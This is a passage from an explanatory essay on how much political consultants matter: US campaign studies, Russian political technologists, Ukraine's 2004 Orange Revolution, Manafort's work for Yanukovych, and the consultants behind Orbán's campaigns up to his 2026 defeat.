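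The link was fairly strong for choice of issues. If all the campaigns connected to a candidate scored one standard deviation higher on emphasising their party's best issues, the model predicted that the candidate would score about 0.35 standard deviations higher. For risk-taking the figure was only about 0.1, and even less after controlling for candidates' ideology. Consultants were not assigned at random, so some candidates may have chosen a firm because they already liked its style.

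Almost every firm worked for only one party, so shared consultants could spread bad ideas as easily as good ones within a party but could rarely carry them to the other. Hewitt and colleagues found that the features of a successful advertisement change from one election to the next, so a firm that copies last cycle's winning message may be spreading one that no longer works.

### Conflicts of interest

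Hobbes suspected that counsellors had interests of their own, and campaign finance records let researchers roughly measure this. *Agency Problems in Political Campaigns* (Martin and Peskowitz, 2017) studies the firms that make television advertisements and buy airtime for congressional candidates. It cites a survey of consultants in which 54% said they often charged a percentage of what the client spent, while only 6% often charged fees that depended on winning. A consultant paid a percentage has a reason to recommend more television, even when getting supporters to vote would be a better use of the money.

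Martin and Peskowitz compared what campaigns paid 297 such firms between 2010 and 2014 with estimates of what the airtime cost. Candidates paid between $1.41 and $1.44 for each extra dollar of airtime. At those rates, if a candidate moves $1 million from canvassing to television, the firm keeps about $300,000 after buying the airtime. Some of that pays for staff and production, but the firm still has a large stake in the decision.

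Markups were lower when clients watched their spending closely. Political action committees, which raise and spend money to influence elections, paid between $2.51 and $2.69 for each dollar of airtime. Their leadership is more diffuse than a candidate's, and some of the people running them had financial interests in the firms they hired. Markups were lower in competitive races, where candidates have more reason to be careful with money. Candidates also seemed to learn from experience, paying lower markups in later campaigns than in their first. Like Machiavelli's prince, a client needs some judgement to get good value from an adviser.

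Republicans paid about 30 cents more than Democrats for each dollar of airtime. Martin and Peskowitz think this is partly because conservative consultants are scarce. Candidates who raise the same amount may therefore get quite different amounts of advertising, however good their consultants' advice is.

Consultants do have reasons to serve their clients well. Winning attracts new business, and most firms employ people who share their clients' politics and presumably want those clients to win. But a candidate who hires experts because they know more will struggle to tell expertise from salesmanship in their advice.

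### What the experiments leave out

Almost all of this evidence comes from recent American elections, where most voters have a settled party loyalty and both sides are well funded. The best data on differences between advertisements come from only one political side. People wrote all the messages, so the results don't show how persuasive AI-written ones would be.

Persuasion is only part of strategy. Kalla and Broockman point out that their experiments don't test the effect of a candidate's positions, personal qualities or overall message, or show how a campaign should divide its money between persuading people and getting supporters to vote. Campaigns can also try to keep the other side's supporters at home. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* examines this tactic and warns that studies of digital campaigns often measure only average effects, so they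 can miss effects on the groups a campaign targets. A consultant who persuades a candidate to drop an unpopular policy might help far more than one who finds a better advertisement, but this is hard to test because researchers can't easily assign policies to candidates at random.

Researchers cannot assign whole campaigns at random. The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work* notes that no candidate will willingly stop advertising on television just to find out whether it works. Experiments therefore have to change one message or contact while both campaigns continue. They can show what an additional advertisement does, but not what would happen if one side had a much better strategist for a whole year.

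If only one candidate tests advertisements, that candidate keeps the whole gain of about 7,000 votes from the earlier example. American candidates rarely have such an advantage for long, because their opponents can hire similar firms and offset it. In the experiments, the nearest thing to a one-sided campaign is early advertising, which sometimes moved voters by several points before the effect faded. The effect might have lasted longer if the other side had never been able to reply, as can happen where a government controls the television stations.

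## Russia's political technologists and their defeat in Ukraine in 2004

Russian strategists who worked for the government often served clients who could take rival candidates off television and off the ballot, which an American strategist can't do. Their record therefore helps to show what campaign advice adds when the client also controls much of the state.

Russians use the term "political technology", which Andrew Wilson, in *Political technology*, describes as a euphemism for a highly developed industry of political manipulation. McFaul (2005), in *Political Charades*, notes that hired firms in Washington also invent grassroots movements and will work for almost anyone who pays. He thinks the fundamental difference is the role of the state. By 2005 the Kremlin had taken control of television and employed many of the political technologists, directly or indirectly.

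Political technologists call the state's assets "administrative resources". These include governors who can pressure public employees, courts that can disqualify a candidate, state television, the police and the officials who count the votes. A political technologist plans how to use these assets as well as how to persuade voters, so his advice is even harder to separate from his client's power than an American consultant's is.

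The main methods are as follows.

- Technologists invent parties to take votes from real ones. Ukraine had a "Green" party in 1998 and a "Women for the Future" party in 2002 that Wilson (2007), in *"Virtual politics" in the ex-Soviet bloc*, considers fakes.
- The government sponsors or co-opts opposition parties, so that discontented voters have somewhere harmless to go.
- Rival groups collect *kompromat*, or compromising material, and publish it or threaten to.
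- Technologists write a story for each election, which they call *dramaturgiia*. The villains were the Communists in 1996, the Chechens in 1999 and 2000, and the oligarchs, Russia's richest businessmen, in 2003 and 2004.
- Officials send television editors lists of topics, called *temniks*, which specify what to cover and how.

Some of these methods achieved less than their inventors might have claimed. Wilson thinks two small parties, Civic Force and the Democratic Party, were meant to keep the liberal party Yabloko well below the 7% of the vote it needed for seats in 2007. They won 1.05% and 0.13%, and Yabloko won 1.6%, so Yabloko would have been more than four points short even with all of their votes.

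### Learning to use the local bosses

Gleb Pavlovsky, a historian whom the Soviet authorities had exiled to the far north for dissident activity, founded a political consultancy in 1995. According to The Conversation, President Boris Yeltsin hired the firm for his 1996 campaign, and Pavlovsky worked on Kremlin strategy and image-building for sixteen years.

One of Pavlovsky's early projects failed. In *The politics of no alternatives or How power works in Russia*, a 2011 Eurozine interview, he says he developed the Congress of Russian Communities for the 1995 parliamentary election. The party offered liberal policies in populist language, and its public face was Alexander Lebed, a general with a frightening voice. Pavlovsky says it came second in all the polls, but it fell short of the 5% needed for seats. He concluded that inflating a bubble was easy but that "to harvest all the votes you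 need local machinery".

Administrative resources alone weren't enough either. In the same election, the prime minister's party won only about 10%. Wilson suggests that early government parties like this one failed partly because they had no enemy to campaign against.

Yeltsin's 1996 campaign warned that the Communists would come back and take people's apartments, a story Pavlovsky admits was largely a myth. The campaign also relied on the political machines of regional bosses, some of whom were disloyal. Pavlovsky says the first round was meant to show the disloyal ones that resistance was useless, so that they would switch to Yeltsin before the run-off. The bosses were in a coordination game, like officers deciding whether to join a coup, because each one's best choice depended on what he expected the others to do.

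By Pavlovsky's account, Yeltsin began the year at 5% and the Communist leader, Gennady Zyuganov, at 40%. Marat Gelman, who co-founded the consultancy, gives 2% and 28% in The Insider's *Being a spin doctor erodes your spirit*. Yeltsin won about 35% in the first round and 54% in the run-off. Both men have reason to overstate how far behind he started, and a poll with many candidates will understate how many people would choose the incumbent over a Communist. Yeltsin's recovery would still have been large if he had started from a somewhat stronger position.

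The campaign's strategy only partly explains Yeltsin's victory. Rich businessmen financed him, the government promised to pay overdue wages, and the main television channels supported him. Gelman also says that he and his colleagues "turned a blind eye to how the governors were counting the votes". He now regards the campaign as a grave mistake, because Yeltsin didn't want to give up control of the media afterwards.

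### Casting a successor

Before the 2000 election, Pavlovsky's team commissioned a survey about people's fears and favourite film heroes. In Frontline's *Gleb Pavlovsky*, recorded in 2017, he says that respondents unexpectedly preferred the actor who had played Stirlitz, a well-mannered Soviet spy in wartime Germany. The team concluded that the next president should be a young, strong intelligence officer. Pavlovsky had the campaign story ready and needed a candidate, and he says he cared little who it was as long as Yeltsin chose him.

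Yeltsin made Vladimir Putin, the head of the security service, prime minister in August 1999. Pavlovsky remembers Putin's initial rating as 3% or 4%. In September, bombs in apartment buildings killed about 300 people, the government blamed Chechens, and Putin sent the army into Chechnya. Pavlovsky and his colleagues doubted that the war was wise, because everyone who had dealt with Chechnya had lost by it. Putin told them he would go to the end whether they wanted it or not. Voters approved, and the decision his strategists had doubted became his most popular. The strategists did persuade him to speak more roughly than he liked, and they sent him out in aircraft and submarines to contrast him with the ailing Yeltsin.

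They could also use television, since NTV was the only national channel independent of the government. Pavlovsky describes Kremlin meetings, held weekly and then daily during the campaign, to decide what news each channel would show and which articles would appear in newspapers. The main targets were Yuri Luzhkov, the mayor of Moscow, and Yevgeny Primakov, a former prime minister, whose party was competing with the Kremlin's new party, Unity, in the December parliamentary election.

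NTV's signal didn't reach the whole country, which allowed Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011), in *Media and Political Persuasion*, to estimate what it did to the vote. About three-quarters of Russians could receive it. Whether a given place could was largely a matter of chance once the researchers had allowed for measurable differences between places. They found that access to NTV

- cut the vote for the government party by 8.9 percentage points;
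- raised the combined vote for the major opposition parties by 6.3 points;
- lowered turnout by 3.8 points.

Unity won about 23% of the national vote. If NTV had the same effect everywhere, Unity would have won nearly seven points more without it (roughly 0.75 × 8.9). The estimated effect is far larger than that of campaign contact in American general elections. Russians had weak party loyalties, and Unity was only a few months old, so many voters presumably had little besides television to inform their choice.

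The result supports Pavlovsky's belief that television was important more than it supports the idea that he was important himself. The researchers measured the effect of an extra channel, not how much a well-written script added. Someone still had to decide what the government's channels should broadcast, but a less gifted strategist with the same channels might have done nearly as well. Companies linked to the state took over NTV in 2001, and from then on the Kremlin faced much less competition for viewers.

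Putin won the presidency in March 2000 with an official 52.9% of the vote. Wilson's *Virtual Politics* puts the true figure in the high forties, which would have forced a run-off, but McFaul notes that the book provides no documentation. Many of Wilson's sources worked in a trade that specialised in deception, which is a problem for anyone studying it.

### Did the economy make Putin popular?

*Presidential Popularity in a Hybrid Regime* (Treisman, 2011) gives the technologists a much smaller role. Treisman analysed Russian presidents' approval ratings since 1991 and found that they closely followed what people thought of the economy, which in turn followed objective economic indicators. Wars, terrorist attacks and media manipulation also mattered, but he concluded that economic circumstances explain well both Putin's unprecedented popularity and Yeltsin's decline.

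In a talk summarised by the Carnegie Endowment (2011), Treisman described how falling oil prices and a struggling economy eroded Yeltsin's popularity until the financial crisis of 1998 destroyed what was left of it. The economy then began to recover, helped by external factors and Yeltsin-era reforms. It grew by about 7% a year between 1999 and 2008, so almost any president would probably have been popular.

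But the economic recovery doesn't explain why Putin was the president who benefited from it. Primakov was prime minister when it began and could have claimed the credit. The technologists did not cause the recovery, but they probably contributed most in late 1999, when they helped decide which politician would gain from it.

Later events also count against a purely economic explanation. In early 2014 Treisman still saw the economy as the enduring source of Putin's popularity. A poll by the independent Levada Center at the time put Putin's approval at 65%. Within about two months Russia had annexed Crimea and his rating had passed 80%, although the economy was barely growing. The rating stayed above 80% for most of the next four years, which included a recession. Much of that rise came from a military decision, as it had in 1999, though state television helped build support for it.

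### Parties, puppets and sovereign democracy

Vladislav Surkov, a former public relations man for the oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky, was deputy head of the presidential administration from 1999 to 2011. Unlike Pavlovsky, who worked on contract, Surkov was an official who could give orders, so he was closer to a chief minister than a pure adviser. He managed the Kremlin's dealings with parties, including United Russia, formed in 2001 when Unity merged with its defeated rival.

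Pavlovsky says the Kremlin's main target in the 2003 parliamentary election was the Communist Party. Kremlin strategists helped create Rodina ("Motherland"), a party that combined nationalism with promises to tax the rich, partly to split the Communist vote. Rodina won 9%, and the Communists fell from 24% to about 13%. But the Kremlin didn't fully control the result. It had expected Yabloko and another liberal party to win seats, and both missed the threshold.

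Khodorkovsky's arrest that October gave the campaign its villain. He had been funding several parties, and Wilson thinks other businessmen learned from his arrest that only the Kremlin was allowed to use political technology.

For Russia's 2004 presidential election, Kremlin officials wanted 70% of the vote for Putin and 70% turnout. They allowed only second-rate opponents to run, which helped Putin win 71.3%, but the lack of competition bored voters, and turnout was only 64.3%. Wilson says that this manipulation then forced officials into more of it, either padding the turnout or inventing more exciting dramas.

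Rodina also became a problem because its leader, Dmitry Rogozin, was popular and too independent. The Kremlin forced him out and, in 2006, merged the party into the duller Just Russia. A controlled opposition party needs a convincing leader to attract votes, but such a leader may stop taking instructions. United Russia had the opposite weakness. One practitioner told Wilson it was "like Pinocchio", trying to become real but unable to because everyone knew that Putin made the decisions.

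In 2006 Surkov gave the system a doctrine by promoting the phrase "sovereign democracy", which implied that Russia was a democracy but that no foreigner could judge whether it was a good one. Aspen Institute Central Europe's *A Frustrated Spin Doctor Blows the Whistle* (2017), a review of a book by Pavlovsky, summarises the idea as the people exercising their sovereignty by supporting Putin and the politicians he anoints. A slogan like this mainly lends legitimacy, and it probably mattered more to officials who needed a respectable account of their work than to voters.

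After the Orange Revolution of 2004, in which Ukrainians overturned a rigged election, the Kremlin also sponsored a youth movement called Nashi ("Ours"). Pavlovsky told Wilson that its purpose was to prevent a similar revolution in Russia. But Wilson thinks some technologists exaggerated this "orange threat" to justify their power and fees. In the years that followed, Russia had rising incomes and a popular president, so a revolution was unlikely with or without Nashi.

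### The count in 2011

On 4 December 2011 United Russia won about 49% of the vote in a parliamentary election and kept its majority. Volunteer observers had recorded many violations, and tens of thousands of people protested in Moscow that month. *Field experiment estimate of electoral fraud in Russian parliamentary elections* (Enikolopov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2012) measured how much cheating the observers had prevented.

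Researchers used the random assignment of independent observers to 156 of Moscow's 3,164 polling stations to estimate electoral fraud. Because the assignment was random, a lower result for United Russia where observers were present would indicate fraud elsewhere. They estimated that the party's true share was at least 11 percentage points below the official count, or about 36% instead of 47%. Princeton University's *Field experiment finds significant electoral fraud in Moscow* puts the party's gain from fraud at 635,000 votes or more in Moscow alone.

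The estimate is a minimum because observers presumably missed some of the cheating. But officials might have moved the planned fraud to stations without observers, which would exaggerate the difference. If they had spread it evenly over the other 3,008 stations, however, each would have had only about 5% more fraud, inflating the 11-point difference by roughly half a point.

Moscow may not have been typical. *Election observer effects* (Buzin, Brondum and Robertson, 2016) reports a similar experiment from the same election, with 768 observers in 21 cities. It found only small effects on turnout and on the ruling party's vote. Cheating may have been less common in those cities, or officials may have falsified the results later, outside the polling stations, where observers couldn't see it.

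Statistical evidence covers the whole country but is less direct. Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov (2012), in *Statistical anomalies in 2011–2012 Russian elections revealed by 2D correlation analysis*, found a remarkably high correlation between turnout and the vote for United Russia or Putin. Ballot stuffing would produce this pattern because it raises both numbers. The correlation is not proof by itself, since turnout might also be higher in districts that support the government. The large number of polling stations that reported round percentages for the government side is harder to explain innocently, and looks as if officials were meeting a target.

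Zakharov (2012), in *2011 Russian legislative elections*, cites Shpilkin's estimate that 12 million votes nationwide, or 18% of all votes cast, were fraudulent. United Russia officially received about 32 million of 66 million votes. If all 12 million fraudulent votes were added to its total, its real share would have been (32 − 12) ÷ (66 − 12), or about 37%.

The 11-point effect in Moscow is much larger than most persuasion experiments have found, and it required cooperative election officials rather than special insight. The technologists' subtler work may even have backfired in 2011. Just Russia, a party the Kremlin had helped to build, raised its share from under 8% to 13% after opposition campaigners told people to vote for any party except United Russia.

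### How Pavlovsky and Surkov lost their places

The Kremlin ended Pavlovsky's contract in April 2011. He had wanted President Dmitry Medvedev, to whom Putin had temporarily handed the presidency in 2008, to run for a second term. According to the Aspen Institute's reviewer, Surkov was behind the dismissal.

Pavlovsky misjudged what Putin would do even after working for him for over a decade. Shortly before he lost the contract, Pavlovsky argued in his Eurozine interview that Putin couldn't simply return to the presidency, because he would be following a successor he had picked himself and would spend the whole term explaining the mistake. In September Putin announced that he was returning, and he won comfortably the following March.

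Surkov left the presidential administration in December 2011, weeks after the protests began, and became a deputy prime minister. He lost that post in May 2013, returned in September as an aide responsible for Ukraine policy, and served until Putin dismissed him in February 2020. By then he was famous enough to inspire characters in fiction. The system he designed, with its loyal parties, controlled television and obstacles to real opponents, continued under his successors and became harsher, which suggests that Putin could replace him fairly easily.

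### The campaign for Yanukovych

Ukraine should have suited the technologists. Its president, Leonid Kuchma, controlled the government, most of the main television channels and many regional officials. The economy grew by about 12% in 2004. Kuchma supported his prime minister, Viktor Yanukovych, in that year's presidential election against Viktor Yushchenko, a former prime minister who wanted closer ties with the West.

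Pavlovsky, Sergei Markov and other Moscow specialists went to Kyiv to help Yanukovych. Gelman says that every Ukrainian politician had wanted a Russian technologist and that Yushchenko had employed some too. Yushchenko therefore knew their methods, which may have offset part of the advantage their expertise gave Yanukovych.

The campaign presented Yushchenko as an American puppet and a nationalist who would divide the country. One notorious leaflet showed a map that sorted Ukrainians into three classes, with the Russian-speaking east at the bottom, and claimed this was how Yushchenko saw them. Minor candidates stood mainly to attack him or embarrass him with extremist support. Yanukovych promised to make Russian an official language, and his government raised pensions weeks before the vote. Putin, whom Pavlovsky considered more popular in Ukraine than in Russia, visited before each of the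 first two rounds and answered viewers' questions on Ukrainian television.

In September Yushchenko fell seriously ill with dioxin poisoning, which scarred his face. No court has established who was responsible.

Yushchenko narrowly led Yanukovych in the first round on 31 October, with each winning a little over 39%. After the run-off on 21 November, the election commission announced that Yanukovych had won by 49.5% to 46.6%, but a leading exit poll showed Yushchenko winning by 53% to 44%. Reported turnout in Donetsk, Yanukovych's home region, had risen from about 78% to more than 96% between the rounds. Yushchenko's side later released recordings that seemed to show members of Yanukovych's team discussing how to manipulate the results.

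Hundreds of thousands of people filled the centre of Kyiv and stayed for weeks in freezing weather. The supreme court annulled the run-off on 3 December. Yushchenko won the repeat vote on 26 December by 52% to 44%, a result close to the November exit poll.

Yanukovych's side lost the vote by about eight points, despite favourable television coverage, higher pensions and the Russian president's support, and then couldn't get a false result accepted.

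### Why the same methods failed

McFaul asked in 2005 why Kuchma's side had failed with the tricks that the Kremlin had perfected.

One explanation for the defeat is bad advice. Pavlovsky's interviewers, Zhurzhenko and Krastev, write that many people consider him responsible for an "ill-conceived strategy" that led to the Orange Revolution. The anti-Western script probably helped Yanukovych in the east and south, where many people already distrusted Yushchenko, but it also gave the rest of the electorate, which was larger, a strong reason to vote against him. The Russian team may not have understood how bad foreign help would look to many Ukrainians, especially after Putin congratulated Yanukovych before the official result.

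Pavlovsky blames Kuchma for the defeat. He says Kuchma considered running again until the spring, settled on Yanukovych only in June and then controlled the campaign so closely that Yanukovych couldn't present himself as the future president. Moscow accepted a candidate it hadn't chosen. Kuchma's staff once showed Pavlovsky into a waiting room, brought in the American ambassador, apologised and led Pavlovsky out again, apparently to let each man know about the other.

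This account is self-interested, like most losing consultants' explanations. Part of it is believable, because an adviser who doesn't control the choice of candidate has limited influence over the result. Yanukovych had two criminal convictions from his youth and, Pavlovsky thought, a tendency to lose his nerve in a crisis. But he was electable, since he won a largely fair election in 2010 after taking advice from the American consultant Paul Manafort. Pavlovsky also admits that he didn't really know why the Kremlin always backed presidents and their chosen successors in other post-Soviet states, a habit that a good strategist might have questioned.

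Kuchma's side also had less control of television than it seemed. Channel 5, owned by a businessman who supported Yushchenko, broadcast the protests continuously. Within days, journalists at the main channels rebelled against the temniks. On one state news programme, the sign-language interpreter ignored the script and told deaf viewers that the official result was false. The Russian evidence from 1999 makes it plausible that one independent channel could lower the government candidate's vote share by several points. But Channel 5 reached only part of the country, and its greatest effect may have been to show people that others were already in the streets.

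The crowds mattered, because without them the court and parliament would have faced much less pressure. But protesters also came out in Belarus in 2006 and in Russia in 2011 and 2012, and both governments survived. The difference was probably the loyalty of officials. Kuchma was about to leave office, so nobody had much to gain by taking risks for him, and his business allies had begun making their own arrangements. The New York Times reported in January 2005 that interior troops had started moving towards Kyiv on 28 November and that senior security officers had warned against a crackdown. Pavlovsky says that even Kuchma's closest bodyguards changed sides, and that Putin was shocked to see a state apparatus collapse.

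The best explanation seems to be that the protests and the split in the elite reinforced each other. Each official who defected made a crackdown less likely, which made protesting safer, and each day of protest made staying with Kuchma look less wise. Administrative resources depend on the cooperation of officials, who stop cooperating when they expect the client to fall. Yeltsin's 1996 campaign had used the same logic to keep regional bosses on his side, by convincing them that he couldn't lose.

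Russian technologists learned from the defeat. They used the 2006 election in Belarus to test ways of countering what they thought had triggered the Orange Revolution. Friendly pollsters published exit polls that matched the official result, so that an honest poll would not be enough to prove fraud. Four days of early voting made election day less of an occasion. The authorities threatened protesters with long prison sentences, limited who could return to the main square and filmed demonstrators using a manhole as a toilet, then accused them of poisoning the water supply. Wilson considers the effort successful, but it is hard to know how much the new techniques added, because President Alexander Lukashenko already had a more loyal security service than Kuchma and faced no independent television.

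Putin drew a different conclusion from the defeat in Ukraine. Pavlovsky says that after watching the Kremlin plan the news in 1999, Putin assumed that everyone worked this way and imagined that "some American Pavlovsky guy" had organised the Ukrainian protests. In an interview with Parfitt, Pavlovsky describes Putin's belief that people in the West also use money to buy intellectuals and arrange politics. If Pavlovsky is right, the advisers who taught Putin to manage opinion also made it harder for him to recognise spontaneous public opinion.

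### Kremlin campaigns abroad in 2025 and 2026

Gelman helped Sergei Kiriyenko run for mayor of Moscow in 1999. Kiriyenko has managed Russia's domestic politics from the Kremlin since 2016, and more recently he has also taken on elections in countries that Russia wants to influence.

In Moldova's parliamentary election of September 2025, the government accused Russia of spending heavily on vote-buying and disinformation, much of it through the network of Ilan Shor, a fugitive businessman. The BBC found a network that offered to pay people to post pro-Russian propaganda and conduct a fake poll. The pro-European governing party still won just over 50% of the vote and 55 of the 101 seats. The result doesn't prove the operation had no effect. The Moldovan authorities also had resources, and they excluded two pro-Russian parties in the last days before the vote.

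Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, had more resources because his allies controlled much of the country's media. VSquare, an investigative news outlet, reported in March 2026 that Kiriyenko's people had sent a small team to Budapest to help Orbán. He lost the election that April by a wide margin after sixteen years in office. A few visiting specialists could hardly have changed the result much.

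Moscow did better in Abkhazia, a breakaway region of Georgia that depends on Russian money, energy and troops. Protesters had forced out Abkhazia's president in November 2024 after he agreed to an unpopular investment deal with Russia, and Moscow had suspended payments to the region. Kremlin technologists then worked for Badra Gunba, the acting president, while Russia sent electricity and restored some of its aid. Gunba won the run-off in March 2025 with about 55% of the vote.

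## Western campaign consultants working for foreign strongmen

After Russian strategists failed to make Viktor Yanukovych president of Ukraine in 2004, his party hired the American consultant Paul Manafort. Manafort had worked on Republican presidential campaigns since the 1970s, and his Washington firm had lobbied for rulers such as Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines. Consultants like him rarely know a foreign country as well as its own politicians do, but they can sell several other things.

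- Polling tells the client which voters he could win and what worries them.
- Message discipline means choosing a few themes and getting the candidate and his party to keep repeating them.
- Negative campaigning gives people reasons to vote against the opponent.
- Access means introductions to Western officials and favourable treatment in the Western press. VSquare reports that Hungary's foreign ministry paid an American, David Reaboi, "to generate positive US media coverage of Hungary", partly by posting on Twitter.

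Access isn't strategic counsel, but it may be the best reason to hire a foreigner, since a local adviser would struggle to supply it.

### Manafort and Yanukovych

Manafort advised Yanukovych and his Party of Regions from 2005 to 2014. By most accounts he commissioned detailed polls, put Yanukovych in better suits, had him practise his Ukrainian and made him keep to a script. In early 2006 the American embassy asked in a cable, which later leaked, whether the party was having an "extreme makeover". But the party still promised to protect the Russian language and opposed joining NATO, positions that appealed to much the same regions that had supported Yanukovych in 2004.

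Whether Yanukovych held office in 2006 and 2007 depended more on his opponents' quarrels than on his own party's vote. His Party of Regions came first in the parliamentary election of March 2006, with 32%. The two main parties of the Orange Revolution won 36% together, but their leaders had fallen out, and President Viktor Yushchenko had dismissed Yulia Tymoshenko as prime minister the previous September. Economic growth had also slowed from 12% to about 3%. Yanukovych became prime minister in August only because the Socialists, a small party that had supported the revolution, changed sides. In an early election the next year, his party raised its share to 34%, but he lost the job because his opponents formed a coalition.

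Yanukovych won the presidency in February 2010, beating Tymoshenko by 49% to 45%. About 12.5 million people voted for him, slightly fewer than the 12.8 million who did when he lost in December 2004. The vote for his opponent fell much further, from 15.1 million for Yushchenko in 2004 to 11.6 million for Tymoshenko. The economy had shrunk by about 15% in 2009, while she was prime minister. Yushchenko urged people to support neither candidate, and about 1.1 million voted "against all", more than Yanukovych's margin of 0.9 million.

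These figures suggest that Yanukovych won mainly because of the Orange coalition's collapse and the recession. Manafort's advice could still have helped him keep many of his own voters after the fraud of 2004, or avoid frightening disappointed Orange supporters into turning out against him. But any advantage was probably modest, because Tymoshenko also had American advisers, from a firm founded by Barack Obama's strategist David Axelrod.

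After Yanukovych became president, Manafort increasingly sold access. A Ukrainian court jailed Tymoshenko in 2011, and many Western governments considered her trial political. Manafort arranged for two Washington firms to lobby for Ukraine through a supposedly independent organisation in Brussels, and secretly paid former European politicians to defend Yanukovych's government. The US Senate called for Tymoshenko's release anyway. In 2018 Manafort pleaded guilty in the United States to charges that included this unregistered lobbying. Prosecutors said he had earned more than $60 million from his work in Ukraine.

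In November 2013, under pressure from Russia, Yanukovych backed out of an agreement with the European Union that Manafort's lobbying had promoted. Protesters filled the centre of Kyiv again, and the following February police shot dozens of them. Yanukovych still had Manafort as his consultant when his allies in parliament began to desert him and the police withdrew. Without the officials and police who could have kept him in power, he fled to Russia.

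### How Soros became the enemy in Hungary

Arthur Finkelstein, a New York pollster who had worked for Richard Nixon and Ronald Reagan, thought most voters had made up their minds before a campaign began. He believed it was easier to discourage the opponent's supporters than to convert them, and easier to get a candidate's own supporters to vote if they had somebody to vote against. For *The Unbelievable Story Of The Plot Against George Soros*, Grassegger (2019) interviewed Finkelstein's partner, George Birnbaum, about how the two men applied this theory for Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's opposition leader.

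By Birnbaum's account, the Israeli politician Benjamin Netanyahu introduced them to Orbán in 2008. Hungary had just needed an international bailout, and they told Orbán to attack "the bureaucrats" and "foreign capital". According to New Internationalist, Finkelstein also advised Orbán's party, Fidesz, to keep Orbán largely out of sight. Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats in 2010. Birnbaum was amazed at how easy it was, which suggests that the governing Socialists would have lost anyway. But Fidesz won only five seats more than it needed for the two-thirds majority that let it rewrite the constitution, so the consultants may have mattered a great deal if they added even a percentage point or two to its vote.

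After the victory, the consultants had no strong opponent left. Finkelstein suggested targeting George Soros, a Hungarian-born Jewish financier who funded liberal causes in the region. Soros wasn't a politician, so he couldn't easily respond. A government-aligned newspaper attacked groups connected to him in August 2013, and police later raided one organisation. In 2015 Soros called for the European Union to plan for a million asylum-seekers a year, and Orbán accused him of trying to flood Hungary with refugees. By July 2017 the government had put up posters of Soros's face across the country.

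Birnbaum wouldn't tell Grassegger whether he and Finkelstein had written slogans, or how much control they had over the campaign. JTA's *A magazine claims Netanyahu associates spearheaded an anti-Soros campaign* points out that the story seems to rest on Birnbaum alone, and that Finkelstein was dying of lung cancer when the posters went up, four years after he supposedly gave the advice. JTA considers the dispute over migration a better explanation, because Orbán and Soros really did disagree about it. The Intercept (2019) accepts that the consultants spread the idea of Soros as a hidden enemy in Hungary, but argues that Fox News had already played a key role in creating it.

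Finkelstein may well have suggested Soros as the target, though Orbán may well have found him without Finkelstein's help. *The public opinion effects of antisemitic elite cues* (Hamrak, Jenne and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how Soros's name affected support for policies after years of this campaign. The researchers asked 2,300 Hungarians about nine policies, such as aid to Africa and investment in renewable energy, in a partly random order. Halfway through, they told respondents that Soros supported the remaining policies. This lowered support among government voters by about 2.6 percentage points and raised it among opposition voters by about 1.4, although the second result was less robust. Support in the two groups had differed by about nine points on average, so the endorsement widened the gap by almost half.

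That is roughly what Finkelstein's theory would predict, since the name pushed the two sides apart instead of winning anyone over. But the experiment measured opinions on policies, not votes, and respondents who already identified strongly with their side reacted most. Showing some respondents an antisemitic statement beforehand didn't strengthen the effect, though the researchers caution that hidden prejudice might work in ways such an open statement can't reveal.

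### Election rules and friendly owners

Orbán also used his 2010 majority to change how Hungarians elected their parliament. *Hungary's Viktor Orbán can thank the US* (Faraji and Drutman, 2022) describes how Fidesz made parliament smaller, raised the share of seats from single-member districts and drew the new districts to its own advantage. Fidesz also abolished the second round of voting, so a candidate could win a district with much less than half of the vote if the opposition was divided.

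Another new rule gave winners a bonus. Hungarian voters choose a district candidate and a party list, and the system had long added losing candidates' votes to their party's list total. From 2014 it also added the votes that winning candidates hadn't needed to win. If a Fidesz candidate beat a Socialist by 20,000 votes to 12,000, the Socialist list still gained 12,000 votes, but the Fidesz list now gained 7,999.

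Fidesz's share of the list vote fell from 53% in 2010 to 45% in 2014, the first election after the campaign against Soros began. The new electoral rules protected it from the effects of that loss, and it still won 133 of the 199 seats, or two-thirds. Soros wasn't its main theme that year. *We were deceiving ourselves*, an investigation by the Hungarian news outlet Direkt36, reports that Fidesz built its 2014 campaign on cuts to household utility bills and turned to migration in 2018.

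Fidesz's supporters also controlled most of what Hungarians read and watched. In 2018 friendly owners gave more than 400 news outlets to a single foundation, and the government exempted the deal from competition rules. This control of the media made Fidesz's slogans more effective, regardless of who wrote them.

Finkelstein died in August 2017, but Orbán won two-thirds of the seats again in 2018 and in 2022, when he took 54% of the vote. Finkelstein may still have contributed to these wins, because Fidesz's own staff had learned his methods by then. Scheppele (2022) argues in *How Viktor Orbán Wins* that Orbán's skilful use of the war in Ukraine and a large increase in social benefits helped him in 2022, but that the election rules mattered even more.

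### The defeat of April 2026

Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider, broke with the government in February 2024 after it emerged that the president had pardoned a man convicted in a child abuse case. He took over Tisza, a dormant party with a handful of members. Prices had recently risen by as much as 25% a year, and voters already distrusted the older opposition parties.

András Gyürk had managed Fidesz's campaigns since 2010. His method was to find an issue on which about 80% of voters would agree with the government, but in 2025 he couldn't find one. The government banned Budapest's Pride parade, partly to draw Magyar into defending it alongside liberals, but he didn't defend it. Gyürk then told Orbán that his methods couldn't win the election, according to Direkt36, and resigned. Party leaders discussed the campaign with American and British strategists, but nothing came of the talks.

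The job went to Orbán's political director, Balázs Orbán (no relation). He had contacts among American Republicans and wanted to copy Donald Trump's 2024 campaign by fighting for attention every day, mostly online. Fidesz told local organisers to recruit social media volunteers, and one politician met his quota by signing up his child and an 80-year-old neighbour. The government promised cheap mortgages, tax cuts and larger pensions. When these promises failed to raise its support, it went back to warning about Ukraine and the war. The Budapest branch of Fidesz posted an AI-generated video in which a soldier shoots a little girl's father.

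Orbán also had foreign support. The Kremlin reportedly sent a small team, and US Vice President JD Vance visited him days before the vote.

Magyar doesn't seem to have relied on any well-known foreign strategist. He spent much of his time visiting small towns. *Breaking the Spell* (D-Hub, 2026), a report for pro-democracy campaigners, counts more than 700 places he visited and 2,500 local groups of supporters. His party, Tisza, won 53% of the list vote to Fidesz's 39%. It got 141 of the 199 seats, or 71%, because Orbán had designed the election rules to enlarge the winner's majority.

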